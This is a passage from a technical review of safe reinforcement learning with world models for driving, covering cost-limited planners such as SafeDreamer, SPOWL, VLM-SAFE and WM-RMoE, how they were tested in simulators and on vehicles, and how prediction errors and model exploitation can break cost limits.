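After 1.5 seconds at constant speed, the car is 32.5 metres from the lorry and needs 62.5 metres to stop, so a good critic outputs a cost close to 1. After 1.5 seconds of full braking, the car is 38 metres away, travelling at 17.5 metres per second, and needs only 31 metres to stop, so the critic's output is close to zero. The planner can therefore favour braking while there is still room to stop.

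The critic can introduce errors of its own. It estimates what will happen if a particular policy takes over at the end of the rollout, so if that policy tends to brake late, the critic overestimates the danger of a state from which a planner could still stop. It may also miss the danger of a stationary lorry on a fast road entirely if the training data contain few such cases. Huang and colleagues left the critic out of OSRP's safety test to avoid such errors.

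A variant called OSRP-Lag uses the critic only for ranking. The safety test stays the same, but when enough sequences pass, the planner ranks them by

$$\hat J_R - \lambda\,\hat J_C$$

instead of return alone. It estimates $\hat J_C$ with the λ-return described earlier, and the PID rule sets the Lagrange multiplier $\lambda$ from the real cost of each training episode.

In the lorry example, suppose keeping speed has a return of 0.95 and an estimated cost of 0.9, and braking has a return of 0.90 and a cost of 0.02. Both pass the 15-step test. With $\lambda$ at 0.1, keeping speed scores 0.860 and braking scores 0.898, so the car brakes. With $\lambda$ at 0.01, the scores are 0.941 and 0.900, so the car keeps its speed. SafeDreamer starts $\lambda$ at zero and caps it at 0.1, so the critic's influence depends on how rewards and costs are scaled. In a navigation task with many obstacles, OSRP-Lag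 was more cautious than OSRP.

### A threshold that follows the policy

In *Safe Planning and Policy Optimization via World Model Learning*, Latyshev, Gorbov and Panov (2025) tried fixed thresholds with and without a cost critic and found problems with each. With the critic, early cost estimates were high because the policy was still unsafe, so almost no plans met a low threshold. The robot therefore explored little and learned slowly, while higher thresholds led to many more violations. Without the critic, planning three steps ahead often revealed danger too late. A threshold of 1 would permit about 70 violations in a 200-step episode, and thresholds low enough to be safe reduced the reward considerably.

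Their method, SPOWL, replaces the fixed number with a comparison. It trains a safe policy with an augmented Lagrangian and a limit of 0.1 on the cost critic's estimate. For each decision, the policy proposes several three-step sequences in the latent space of the world model, which has no image decoder. SPOWL averages their estimated returns and costs, including the critics' estimates of what follows, and uses the two averages as thresholds:

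$$\hat J_R(\text{plan}) \ge \bar J_R(\text{policy}), \qquad \hat J_C(\text{plan}) \le \bar J_C(\text{policy})$$

Sequences that meet both conditions become elites. If too many qualify, SPOWL keeps those with the highest return. If none qualify, it uses the policy's own sequences instead. After the last round, SPOWL compares the planned action with the policy's action again, and executes the planned one only if the critics estimate that it will bring at least as much reward and no more cost.

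The threshold therefore falls as the policy becomes safer. In the tests, planned actions made up more than 60 percent of those executed, and switching generally worked better than using only the planner or only the policy. Latyshev and colleagues compared SPOWL with SafeDreamer and with TD-MPC2, the planning method it builds on, which has no safety constraint. After 5 million training steps in Safety-Gymnasium, with measurements instead of images as input, the average results were:

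| Task | SPOWL reward | SPOWL cost | SafeDreamer reward | SafeDreamer cost | TD-MPC2 reward | TD-MPC2 cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point robot, goal 1 | 26.9 | 1.5 | 12.0 | 10.3 | 27.5 | 52.3 |
| Point robot, goal 2 | 13.7 | 4.8 | 5.2 | 0 | 27.4 | 179.0 |
| Point robot, push | 18.7 | 1.8 | 12.5 | 7.3 | 20.8 | 34.2 |
| Point robot, buttons | 10.0 | 5.4 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 33.4 | 103.3 |
| Car robot, goal 1 | 31.3 | 1.0 | 6.6 | 0 | 34.8 | 51.2 |
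| Doggo robot, goal 1 | 19.0 | 0.3 | 1.1 | 0 | 27.9 | 72.6 |
| Ant robot, goal 1 | 38.9 | 2.0 | 0.2 | 0 | 61.0 | 70.9 |

SPOWL earned more reward than SafeDreamer in every task but had a higher cost in five of the seven. Some of SafeDreamer's zero costs are weak evidence of safety, because the robot hardly moved and so hit nothing. SafeDreamer could not start collecting data in the ant task, because it needs episodes longer than 16 steps and ant episodes could end sooner. SPOWL's cost was highest in the button task, which has moving obstacles and is the most like traffic.

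The adaptive threshold can also accept plans that far exceed the permitted cost, which is a serious drawback for driving. It only requires a plan's expected cost to be no higher than the policy's, so if the policy's expected cost is ten times the permitted level, a plan at nine times that level can pass. The only stated limit is the one used to train the policy. A designer could combine the adaptive threshold with a fixed maximum, but would then have to choose that maximum, which is the same problem a fixed threshold has.

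SPOWL and SafeDreamer also report different effects of reconstruction. Adding a decoder to SPOWL's model lowered the reward and did not improve safety, whereas removing reconstruction from SafeDreamer kept the cost from falling. The likely reason is that SPOWL receives a short list of distances and speeds, while SafeDreamer's network has to find the hazards in an image.

### Where planning helps and where a trained policy does better

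Among SafeDreamer's variants, OSRP did better than BSRP-Lag in the button task, which has moving obstacles, but worse at pushing a box. Huang and colleagues suggest that dexterous techniques are hard to find from a limited number of short samples, and that training in advance suits static tasks that require precision.

SPOWL's results only partly fit this division. In its version of the pushing task, planning reduced violations during training, apparently because it predicted when a badly placed box would lead to trouble. With the four-legged Doggo, which is hard to control, the policy improved quickly, and planning alone caught up only near the end of training.

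The evidence suggests that planning helps most when the danger depends on the next second or two, as when a cyclist swerves, while a policy does better when success takes a long or delicate sequence of actions, such as manoeuvring into a tight parking space. However, this evidence comes from a handful of robot tasks, and SPOWL's policy and planner shared the same critics.

*Think Fast, Plan Selectively* (Goh, Yang and Luan, 2026) tested how well TD-MPC2's planner and a policy trained to imitate it cope with disturbances such as sensor noise, sudden pushes and changed gravity. On a set of simulated movement tasks, the disturbances lowered the planner's return by 25 percent and the policy's by 35 percent. These tasks had no cost limit, so the result concerns performance and not safety.

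### Computing time per decision

A car that makes ten decisions a second has 100 milliseconds for everything from reading the camera to sending the steering command. On an H100, a data-centre processor, Goh and colleagues measured about 26 milliseconds for TD-MPC2's planner to make a decision and about 0.4 milliseconds for the imitating policy. At 25 metres per second, a car travels about 65 centimetres in 26 milliseconds and about one centimetre in 0.4 milliseconds.

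Drawing fewer sequences saves little time, because the processor evaluates them in parallel and fixed overheads dominate. Going from 512 to 64 per round barely changed the planner's time but lowered the return on the movement tasks by 22 percent. Very large numbers of sequences do take longer. With a horizon of 10 and six rounds, Younger's sampling planners needed 0.03 seconds for 512 sequences per round and 1.43 seconds for 131,072, on part of an A100. Using 128 times as many sequences did not clearly reduce violations. Younger's own planner took 0.4 to 0.7 seconds, and 2.2 to 3.6 seconds with the longer horizons.

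All these models were small and took lists of measurements as input. World models for camera images need more computation per step, and AD-E2E-JEPA, described earlier, took 0.8 seconds to plan on a full A100. A processor can evaluate many action sequences in parallel, but it must compute the steps within each rollout one after another, so a longer horizon increases planning time.

Goh and colleagues reduce the average time per step by planning only in unfamiliar situations. Their system measures how far the current latent state is from those the fast policy usually visits, and runs the planner when the distance exceeds a threshold. With one setting, it kept 96 percent of the planner's return on the movement tasks and cut the time per step from 27.3 to 6.5 milliseconds. Under disturbances, it ran the planner on 45 percent of steps instead of 18 percent.

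For a car, this would mainly save energy rather than hardware, because the computer must still be able to finish a full plan in time whenever one is needed. The switch also reacts only after the car has entered an unfamiliar state. Familiar states can be dangerous too. Even if a car has seen thousands of vans approach a junction, it still needs to check whether it can turn ahead of the next one. A switch based on both predicted cost and familiarity would suit driving better.

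## What has been measured in driving simulators and on test vehicles

Beyond the robot tasks of Safety-Gymnasium, a few research teams have tested world models combined with a cost limit in driving. Most of these tests ran in simulators, but two teams also report tests on a real vehicle.

### SafeDreamer in MetaDrive

Huang and colleagues tested BSRP-Lag, the SafeDreamer variant that trains a policy on imagined rollouts, in the driving simulator MetaDrive. The car received a forward camera view and a list of measurements, and had to reach a fixed destination. Each time step in which it hit something or was off the road had a cost of 1. They compared BSRP-Lag with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common model-free method, using a reward adjusted for safety.

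| Method | Trips completed | Average cost per trip |
|---|---|---|
| SafeDreamer | 100% | 2.2 |
| PPO with a shaped reward | 72% | 14.1 |

After 4 million training steps, SafeDreamer's car had learned to stop in dense traffic and continue once the traffic thinned.

The car was trained and tested on the same road, with only the positions of the other vehicles changing between trips, so it could have memorized the road's bends. Hu and colleagues used a harder test, with unfamiliar MetaDrive maps. The comparison with PPO also can't separate the effect of the world model from that of the cost limit, because SafeDreamer has both and PPO has neither.

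### What ten successful trips can show

SafeDreamer's 100 percent comes from ten test trips. If each trip fails independently with probability $p$, the chance of ten successes in a row is $(1-p)^{10}$. The highest failure rate that would still produce such a run at least 5 percent of the time is

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/10} \approx 0.26$$

Ten successes in ten trips are compatible, at 95 percent confidence, with a policy that fails on up to 26 percent of trips. For longer runs without a failure, the upper limit is about 3 divided by the number of trips. Lowering it to 1 percent takes about 300 failure-free trips, and lowering it to one in 80,000, the average US rate of police-reported crashes per ten-kilometre trip, takes about 240,000.

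Ten trips are enough to tell SafeDreamer apart from a much worse policy, because a policy that normally completes 72 percent of its trips would complete ten in a row only about 4 percent of the time. The test is reasonable evidence that SafeDreamer did better than PPO on this road, but very weak evidence that it drives safely. Even the 26 percent limit applies only to trips like those in the test.

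The average cost of 2.2 is more worrying than the completion rate. The car spent about two time steps per trip touching something or off the road, yet still arrived. Two brief steps on the verge count the same as two collisions, so the average does not measure how serious the violations were. But even if only one in a hundred of those steps was a separate collision, the car would collide about once every 45 trips. The cost is also slightly above 2, the limit that Huang and colleagues normally set for tasks with camera input.

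Comparing SafeDreamer with DreamerV3 on two racing tasks isolates the effect of the cost limit better, because DreamerV3 has a similar world model but ignores cost.

| Task | DreamerV3 reward | DreamerV3 cost | SafeDreamer reward | SafeDreamer cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car-Racing | 775.1 | 580.1 | 763.1 | 0.04 |
| FormulaOne | 32.2 | 56.4 | 25.3 | 0.43 |

In Car-Racing, a two-dimensional game seen from above, the cost is the number of steps in which a wheel skids. SafeDreamer almost eliminated skidding while reducing the reward by only 1.5 percent. In FormulaOne, where the car sees the track from the driver's position and must avoid barriers and fences, a similar improvement in safety reduced the reward by 21 percent. The danger in both tasks comes from the car's own speed and steering, so the model does not have to predict what other vehicles will do.

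### Safety scores from a vision-language model

VLM-SAFE, by Qu and colleagues, learns from recordings of DreamerV3 policies that had already learned to drive in CARLA, so its data contain no human driving. CLIP, a vision-language model, gives every recorded scene a safety score. It converts a picture and a written description into two lists of numbers and measures how well they match. The world model then learns to predict the score along with the reward and cost, so CLIP does not have to run during imagined rollouts.

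The score $p$ decides what the policy learns from each action. Training copies actions with the weight

$$w = p\,e^{\beta_1 A_r} + (1-p)\,e^{-\beta_2 A_c}$$

Here $A_r$ is how much more reward the action brings than the policy's average in that state, and $A_c$ is how much more cost. The constants $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$ set how strongly each one counts. Suppose both constants are 1, going has $A_r = 0.5$ and $A_c = 1$, and waiting has $A_r = -0.5$ and $A_c = -1$. If CLIP rates the scene as safe, with $p = 0.9$, going gets a weight of 1.52 and waiting gets 0.82. If $p = 0.1$, going gets 0.50 and waiting gets 2.51. An augmented Lagrangian penalty also pushes the policy towards a cost limit of zero.

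The method depends on CLIP recognising danger. If CLIP gives a high score to a junction where a bus hides a motorcycle, training favours reward there despite the danger.

Qu and colleagues tested the system on four CARLA tasks: a four-lane road, a left turn, a right turn and a longer navigation route. They also trained one version without CLIP and another without CLIP or the cost limit. In the 2025 version of the paper, the two tasks with collisions gave these results:

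| Task | Version | Cost | Drives with a collision | Collisions per km | Speed (m/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four lanes | World model only | 71.8 | 20% | 1.46 | 6.3 |
| Four lanes | With cost limit | 73.2 | 15% | 0.92 | 5.6 |
| Four lanes | With cost limit and CLIP | 69.2 | 5% | 0.46 | 4.3 |
| Navigation | World model only | 48.4 | 10% | 0.36 | 7.1 |
| Navigation | With cost limit | 54.4 | 8% | 0.61 | 6.7 |
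| Navigation | With cost limit and CLIP | 9.2 | 4% | 0.19 | 4.0 |

The full system had the fewest collisions, even per kilometre, a measure that adjusts for the shorter distances it drove. It was also the slowest. On the four-lane road it reached its destination in 70 percent of drives, about as often as the version with only a world model. No version completed the navigation route.

The lower costs in the two tasks did not come from the cost limit alone. On the four-lane road, the full system's cost of 69.2 was still far above the limit of zero. In the left turn, nearly all of the reduction came when the limit was added, which lowered the cost from 17.6 to 0.22. Adding CLIP lowered it only to 0.21. The version with the limit also uses other parts of FOSP, the method for learning from recordings described earlier, so the limit may not account for all of that reduction.

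None of the methods Qu and colleagues compared had a collision in the left turn, including a baseline that had zero cost because it barely moved and never reached its destination. The task was too easy for collision counts to rank the methods. The car's input was an overhead image that also showed where the surrounding vehicles intended to go, which removes much of the uncertainty that makes a real left turn dangerous.

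The results depend on the version of CLIP. On the four-lane road, the largest of four versions gave the cost of 69.2, but the others gave 107, 233 and 211, all higher than the 73.2 that the system reached without a safety score. Although the largest version is the stated default, the paper's main comparison uses results from the smallest one for the left turn and the navigation route. The collision rate on the navigation route is therefore 1 percent in one table and 4 percent in another.

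The length of training, like the cost limit, affects how cautious the car is. Qu and colleagues stopped after 350,000 steps because further training kept reducing the cost but made the car so slow that it could run out of time.

The 2026 revision reports that VLM-SAFE is more robust than its baselines when traffic density differs from that in training. Qu and colleagues point out that simple rules control the other vehicles in CARLA and do not reproduce the variety of human driving. Changing the density is therefore a useful but limited test, because a busier road only adds more vehicles that follow the same rules.

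### Overtaking on a simulated motorway

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Aware Decision-Making for Autonomous Overtaking*, developed a planner called WM-RMoE that considers candidate actions from three sources:

- a policy trained on imagined rollouts with a Lagrange multiplier
- the best plans from the previous time step
- hand-written traffic rules, which set the distance to the vehicle ahead and decide when a lane change is acceptable

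A small network sets how much to draw from each source, and gives the rules more weight when the best plans differ widely. The planner runs the candidates through a recurrent state-space model for up to 15 steps and rejects those whose predicted cost exceeds a limit. It then groups the best remaining plans into clusters, which avoids the unsafe averages that the ordinary cross-entropy method can produce.

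Liu and colleagues ran their tests in highway-env, a simulator set up here as a four-lane motorway with all traffic going the same way. They ran 100 drives at each of three traffic densities, and each drive lasted 20 seconds. The software received the exact positions and speeds of up to four nearby vehicles. The table gives the share of drives without a collision. SAC is a standard model-free method, and SAC-Lag adds a Lagrange multiplier to it.

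| Method | World model | Cost limit | Low density | Medium density | High density |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC | No | No | 89.0% | 81.0% | 58.0% |
| SAC-Lag | No | Yes | 86.1% | 82.0% | 62.4% |
| DreamerV3 | Yes | No | 90.5% | 83.0% | 65.2% |
| SafeDreamer | Yes | Yes | 91.2% | 85.0% | 78.5% |
| WM-RMoE | Yes | Yes | 100% | 97.8% | 91.6% |
| Traffic rules alone | No | No | 100% | 100% | 100% |

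WM-RMoE did much better than SafeDreamer, and its lead grew in denser traffic, with 50 percent more vehicles than in training. But the hand-written rules alone produced no collisions. The comparison favors the rules because the surrounding vehicles follow the same rules with randomly varied settings, and real drivers are less orderly. Still, a learned system that collides in 8.4 percent of dense-traffic drives needs some advantage to justify the risk, such as faster progress. Liu and colleagues don't report reward, cost or speed for the rules, so these results don't show whether the learned system has such an advantage.

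The rules also account for much of WM-RMoE's lead over SafeDreamer. When Liu and colleagues removed the rules as a source of candidates, the share of collision-free drives at medium density fell from 97.8 to 85.4 percent, close to SafeDreamer's 85.0. Removing the plans remembered from the previous step lowered it further, to 74.5 percent. The learned policy and world model therefore do not match the full system's result on their own.

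At medium density the car covered about 600 metres per drive and collided in 2.2 percent of drives, or about once every 27 km. At low density it had no collisions in 100 drives, but that result is still compatible with a collision rate of up to 3 percent of drives, or roughly one every 20 km.

Liu and colleagues also compared planning horizons of 5, 10, 15 and 20 steps. With the two shortest, the planner missed dangers further ahead. With 20 steps, training became unstable, which they attribute to accumulating prediction errors. The best horizon, 15 steps, covers only about half the distance the car needs to stop from its average speed of 30.8 metres per second. That can be enough when all vehicles are moving in the same direction at similar speeds, but a stationary queue beyond a bend would be a much harder test.

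To test whether the software could run in a car, the researchers installed the trained policy on a small onboard computer and connected it to the simulator by cable. This setup tests the computing hardware and communication, but leaves out cameras, tyres and other drivers.

### Tests on real vehicles

*Safedrive dreamer* (Li, Peng and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to bringing together safe reinforcement learning, world models and autonomous driving. It combines a world model with a constrained Markov decision process and transfers what the system learns in simulation to the real world. The aim is to replace much of the trial and error on the road with predictions. It also uses a PAC-Bayesian bound on how much performance can change between the simulator and reality.

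They tested the system in both settings and report that it outperformed existing systems by 3.8 percent in key safety metrics, especially in avoiding collisions and reducing risk. A single percentage for several metrics can describe very different improvements. If 90 percent of drives with an older system are free of collisions, a gain of 3.8 percentage points raises that share to 93.8 percent and cuts the share of drives with a collision by more than a third. If the figure means 3.8 percent fewer collisions, a collision rate of 5 percent falls only to 4.81 percent.

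The two readings also require very different amounts of testing. Researchers would need about 800 drives with each system to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the first improvement at the usual 5 percent significance level, and about 200,000 with each to detect the second. That many drives are feasible in a simulator, but not for a small team with one test vehicle. Reports of a real-world result of this size should therefore include the number of drives and collisions.

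A car can also do better than another system and still exceed its cost limit. In the left-turn example, 3.8 percent fewer collisions would lower the risk of going at once from 0.02 to 0.019, still almost four times the limit. The direct test would be to set a limit, measure the cost on the real vehicle and compare the two.

NavSecure has a similar design, and its vehicle test is hard to interpret. In *Enhancing Autonomous Driving Safety through World Model-Based Predictive Navigation*, Ding, Lin and colleagues (2024) first trained a recurrent state-space model and policy on simple straight and curved drives in CARLA. They then continued training on a PIX-Hooke, a small electric test vehicle with cameras and a laser scanner. When the vehicle behaved unsafely, a person intervened, and the researchers reset the scene and tried again. They began with stationary obstacles and later added small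 remote-controlled vehicles.

They compared NavSecure with DayDreamer, a version of Dreamer for physical robots, and with Efficient-RL, an earlier reinforcement learning system for real cars:

| Method | Metres per intervention | Share of journey without intervention | Travel time |
|---|---|---|---|
| DayDreamer | 86.1 | 82.3% | 21 s |
| Efficient-RL | 91.6 | 77.5% | 27 s |
| NavSecure | 92.8 | 89.3% | 21 s |

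NavSecure did best or tied for best on each measure, but its lead over Efficient-RL in distance per intervention is only 1.2 metres. At 92.8 metres per intervention, a person would have to take over about 108 times on a ten-kilometre trip. The table covers what Ding and colleagues call a simple scenario, and the paper does not report the number of trials or collisions.

The paper also leaves unclear how strongly the cost limit affected the vehicle. It presents the task as a constrained Markov decision process, but the printed constraint contains an expected total cost with no limit, and the description of policy training mentions only reward. Ding and colleagues claim exceptional performance in emergencies such as sudden obstacles, but they list sudden pedestrians, lane-changing vehicles, night driving and bad weather among tests still to be done.

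World models have already contributed to driver-assistance products on public roads, but without a limit on expected harm. *Learning to Drive from a World Model* (2025) describes a steering policy for openpilot, an open-source driver-assistance system. The policy was trained to steer as a person would in a simulator built from recorded human driving, where a world model generated both the camera images and the correct actions to learn from. The researchers report that such policies work well enough to be useful in driver-assistance products, which is evidence that behaviour learned in a world model can transfer to real roads. The work does not test whether a car can keep expected harm below a chosen limit, and the policy controls only steering, with speed and braking left to future work.

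### Separating the world model from the cost limit

The costs in these studies cannot be compared directly, because each study defines cost differently. For example, WM-RMoE's average cost of 11.3 at medium density adds a continuous measure of nearby risk to penalties of 5 for a collision or a lane violation, so even an incident-free drive has some cost. Collisions per kilometre would be easier to compare, although a kilometre on an empty road is not equivalent to one at a busy junction.

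It is also hard to tell whether an improvement comes from the world model or the cost limit. The clearest evidence is in the first four rows of Liu and colleagues' comparison, which cover methods with neither, each alone, and both. In dense traffic, adding only a cost limit to SAC raised the share of collision-free drives by 4.4 percentage points, and switching to a world model without a limit raised it by 7.2. SafeDreamer, which has both, was 20.5 points higher than SAC, well above the sum of the separate gains. This fits the idea that a cost limit is more useful when the car can predict danger.

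The evidence is still limited. The reported spreads in dense traffic range from 4 to almost 10 points, and at medium density all four methods are within 4 points of one another. SAC and Dreamer also differ in more than the world model, including how their networks represent a scene. SafeDreamer earned the lowest reward of the four at low and medium density. Since the reward is mainly for speed, SafeDreamer may have avoided some collisions by driving more slowly.

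A more controlled experiment would keep the world model fixed and change only how training uses its cost predictions. *Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Imagination* (2026) does this for groups of cooperating agents, outside driving. One version replaced the learned Lagrange multiplier with a fixed weight that counted a unit of predicted cost as much as a unit of reward. This version incurred less than half the cost of a learner that ignored cost, and it met a strict limit that the version with the learned multiplier did not. Apparently the model's cost predictions were good enough to meet the limit, and the adjustment of the multiplier was the weaker part of the method.

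That result comes from one task per benchmark and could be reversed in traffic, where collisions are rarer and other drivers are harder to predict. To find out, researchers would need to record the predicted cost of each manoeuvre and the cost that followed. Liu and colleagues compared predictions with outcomes visually, by decoding their model's predictions into images and setting them beside the simulator's. The images matched well, but a small error in the gap between two cars can be hard to see and still determine whether they collide.

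## How prediction errors break the cost limit

A world model that underestimates danger also makes the Lagrange multiplier λ too small. In the earlier left turn, the model predicted a collision probability of 0.002 for going at once, when the real probability was 0.02 and the limit was 0.005. The update rule therefore computes an excess of 0.002 − 0.005 = −0.003 and lowers λ until it reaches zero. The car then always goes at once, at four times the permitted risk, but the training log records a cost 60 percent below the limit and a multiplier of zero, as it would for a safe policy.

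Planning has the same weakness. Wang and colleagues point out that a planner can find no violations and still be unsafe if the world model fails to predict the dangerous event.

### How far the real cost can exceed the prediction

The simulation lemma limits how far apart the real and predicted totals can be. Kearns and Singh introduced it for rewards in 2002, and *Conservative and Adaptive Penalty for Model-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* adapts it to costs. In its basic form, the lemma assumes that the same policy acts in the model and in reality, that the cost of each step is known and lies between 0 and 1, and that the model's next-state probabilities are nearly right for every state and action. Total variation distance measures the error in these probabilities as the largest difference between the real and predicted probabilities of any event. If the van brakes 50 percent of the time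 and the model predicts 50.1 percent, the distance is 0.001.

Let $J(s)$ be the real expected discounted cost from state $s$, and $J_\phi(s)$ the model's prediction. The cost of the first step is the same in both, so the two differ only because of what follows:

$$J(s) - J_\phi(s) = \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}\Big[\mathbb{E}_{s'\sim P}\big[J(s') - J_\phi(s')\big] + \mathbb{E}_{s'\sim P}\big[J_\phi(s')\big] - \mathbb{E}_{s'\sim P_\phi}\big[J_\phi(s')\big]\Big]$$

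The first term in the brackets is the same gap one step later, which is at most $\Delta$, the largest gap in any state. The other two terms average the same prediction using the real and the predicted probabilities. No prediction can exceed $1/(1-\gamma)$, the discounted cost of a violation at every step forever, so misplacing a share $\varepsilon$ of the probability changes the average by at most $\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$. Therefore

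$$\Delta \le \gamma\Delta + \frac{\gamma\varepsilon}{1-\gamma}, \qquad \text{which gives} \qquad |J_C - J_C^\phi| \le \Delta \le \frac{\gamma\varepsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

One factor of $1/(1-\gamma)$ arises because the model can make an error at every step, and the other because each error can affect all later costs.

With $\gamma$ at 0.99 and $\varepsilon$ at 0.001, the bound is 9.9. This is too loose to guarantee a cost limit of 1, because a policy with a predicted cost of 0.5 could have a real cost of up to 10.4. With SafeDreamer's $\gamma$ of 0.997, the bound rises to 111.

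The derivation exaggerates a little. As Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, explain, it lets the model misplace new probability at every step, even after the real and predicted futures have nothing left in common. Their corrected bound, for a known cost, is

$$\frac{1}{1-\gamma} - \frac{1}{1-\gamma(1-\varepsilon)}$$

This lowers the bound only from 9.9 to 9.0, and *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) proves that it cannot be lowered further. For example, suppose the model predicts that the car will stay in a safe state forever, but at each step there is a 0.001 chance of entering a state that costs 1 at every later step. The predicted cost is zero and the real cost is 9.0, so the error reaches the bound. The paper concludes that improvements have to come from training the model differently,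 because better analysis of the gap cannot help much.

Driving is usually less extreme than this example. If a collision costs 1 and ends the drive, the total cost cannot exceed 1, and the same derivation gives a bound of $\gamma\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$, or 0.099. This is still about 20 times the left-turn limit of 0.005. For the bound to be a tenth of the limit, the model must misplace no more than one part in 200,000 of the probability at each step.

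The lemma gives the largest increase in cost that errors of a given size could cause, so the real increase may be smaller than 9.9. Many errors overestimate danger or concern irrelevant details, such as a pedestrian walking away from the junction. Total variation also doesn't measure distance, so a model that is certain the van will be one centimetre from its true position has the maximum error of 1, although the mistake is harmless. And nobody can measure $\varepsilon$ for every state and action in traffic. The lemma is therefore a poor tool for certifying a car, but it shows that a small error per step doesn't guarantee that a policy meets its limit.

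### Three errors that produce the same prediction

The lemma treats the cost of each state as known, but SafeDreamer has to learn it too, using the cost head and the cost critic. In the left turn, an error in any of three places could turn 0.02 into 0.002:

- **Predicted traffic.** The van would really hit the car in 20 of every 1,000 turns, but in the model it brakes in time in 18 of those 20.
- **Cost head.** The model predicts all 20 collisions, but the cost head has seen few examples and outputs 0.1 at the moment of impact instead of 1.
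- **Cost critic.** The rollout ends after 1.5 seconds, before the van arrives, and the critic estimates the remaining cost at 0.002.

The multiplier responds identically in all three cases, but the errors grow in different ways.

Errors in predicted traffic compound because the model predicts each state from the one it predicted before. *How to Train Your Robot with Deep Reinforcement Learning; Lessons We've Learned* (2021) warns that this can happen over a long plan even when the model predicts single steps accurately. In Lobel and Parr's analysis, if a model misplaces 1 percent of the probability at each step, the real and predicted futures still overlap by at least 86 percent after 15 steps. The guaranteed overlap falls to 49 percent after 70 steps, when a van seven seconds away arrives.

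An error in the cost head does not change the next predicted state, so it adds up over time without compounding. With $\gamma$ at 0.99, an error of 0.001 per step changes the total discounted cost by at most 0.1, compared with at most 9.9 for an equally large error in the traffic probabilities.

The critic's error enters the total only once, but discounting removes only 4 percent of it after 15 steps with $\gamma$ at 0.997. Short rollouts therefore rely heavily on the critic. *Revisiting Model-based Value Expansion* (2022) describes such rollouts as a common response to accumulating model error.

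When real collisions exceed the prediction, the designer needs to know whether the predicted motion, the cost head, or the critic is wrong. Longer rollouts can help with a bad critic, but they let prediction errors compound further and don't fix a bad cost head. The designer can use recorded drives to check each part separately, by comparing predicted positions with real ones, running the cost head on real frames with known costs, and comparing the critic's estimates with the costs that followed.

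A small prediction error can matter more than a large one. Wang and colleagues call an error decision-critical if it changes a safety-relevant decision, such as whether a plan is allowed or which plan ranks as safest. Suppose a planner rejects any manoeuvre with a predicted collision probability above 0.005. Predicting 0.015 instead of 0.02 has no effect because the planner rejects the manoeuvre either way. Predicting 0.004 instead of 0.006 is a smaller error, but it makes the planner allow a manoeuvre it should reject.

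### Why optimisation finds the model's errors

A search for the highest reward within a cost limit favours actions whose danger the model underestimates. Researchers call this model exploitation. As a result, overestimates and underestimates of danger cancel out less than they would if prediction errors were unrelated to the actions the car chooses.

Suppose a planner compares waiting with 500 ways of turning ahead of the van, each with a real collision probability of 0.02. The model predicts 0.002 for a random 1 percent of these turns and the correct 0.02 for the rest, so its average prediction of 0.0198 is almost exactly right. The planner rejects every turn with an accurate prediction, because 0.02 exceeds the limit, and executes one of the about five turns whose risk the model underestimates. At least one such turn is available 99.3 percent of the time, so the car almost always goes,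 at four times the permitted risk. A more thorough search makes this failure more likely, since with only ten candidates the chance would be 9.6 percent.

Policies trained on imagined rollouts can also exploit the model's errors. Ha and Schmidhuber, in *World Models* (2018), warn that an agent trained inside a learned model can easily find a policy that does well there but fails in the real environment, usually because it visits states unlike those in the training data. They made exploitation harder by using a model that predicts a range of possible outcomes instead of a single one. SafeDreamer's random latent states work similarly, but they don't help if every sample omits the motorcycle behind the bus.

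Low average error on recorded drives cannot rule out exploitation, because the trained policy may enter situations that are rare in the recordings. *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020), a tutorial on learning from recordings, explains that a new policy queries the model in the states that the policy itself visits. Suppose drivers pull out two seconds ahead of a van in one of every 10,000 recorded turns, and the model assigns half the probability to the wrong outcomes in that situation. This adds only 0.00005 to the model's average error on the recordings. If the trained policy pulls out like this every time, the model's average error on the policy's turns is 0.5. A version of the simulation lemma in *Reward-Free Curricula for Training Robust World Models* (2023) instead averages the error over the states and actions that the policy reaches inside the model.

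*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) proves that the problem is nearly unavoidable. It calls a model exploitable if one policy scores higher than another in the model but lower in reality. For problems with finitely many states and actions, every imperfect model is exploitable over the set of all policies, except in trivial cases or when the model happens to rank all policies correctly. The result holds even among nearly optimal policies.

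Many of these reversals may be too small to matter, so the paper also calculates a safe horizon, within which the model and reality can never rank two options in opposite orders, each by more than a chosen amount. For cost, an error of 0.001 per step and a tolerance of 1 give a safe horizon of about 33 steps, or 3.3 seconds at ten steps a second. SafeDreamer's discount factor of 0.997 corresponds to a horizon of 333 steps. Beyond the safe horizon, the theorem no longer rules out a large reversal, though one may not occur.

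Experiments do not always find serious exploitation. *Dream-MPC* (2026) compared predicted and actual returns for a planner swinging up a simulated two-part pendulum, in ten test episodes for each of three training runs. The differences were quite small, which the paper attributes to a short prediction horizon and replanning at every step. Replanning should help a car too, because each new camera frame replaces predicted positions with observed ones. But the pendulum task had no cost limit, and a model can predict the average return accurately while missing a danger that appears in one drive in a thousand.

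### Correcting the multiplier with real collisions

One partial remedy is to set λ from the cost of real episodes, as Huang and colleagues do in the planning variant OSRP-Lag. In the left turn, the real collision rate of 0.02 exceeds the limit by 0.015, so λ rises instead of falling to zero.

Correcting the multiplier λ does not correct the model that predicts the cost of each action. Suppose the model predicts a cost of 0.002 for going and, correctly, 0.001 for waiting. Going earns 4 more reward than waiting, so λ has to exceed 4/(0.002 − 0.001) = 4,000 before waiting scores higher. With accurate predictions, about 210 would be enough. At the same step size, λ needs about 19 times as many updates to get there, and until then the car keeps going without waiting. If the model predicts the same cost for both actions, no value of λ will make the car wait.

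The correction also depends on real violations, which are rare on the road. A car that crashes four times as often as the average American driver would have one police-reported crash per 20,000 ten-kilometre trips. The measured cost would be zero for most of that distance, so the multiplier λ would fall, and only a crash would reveal that it was too low.

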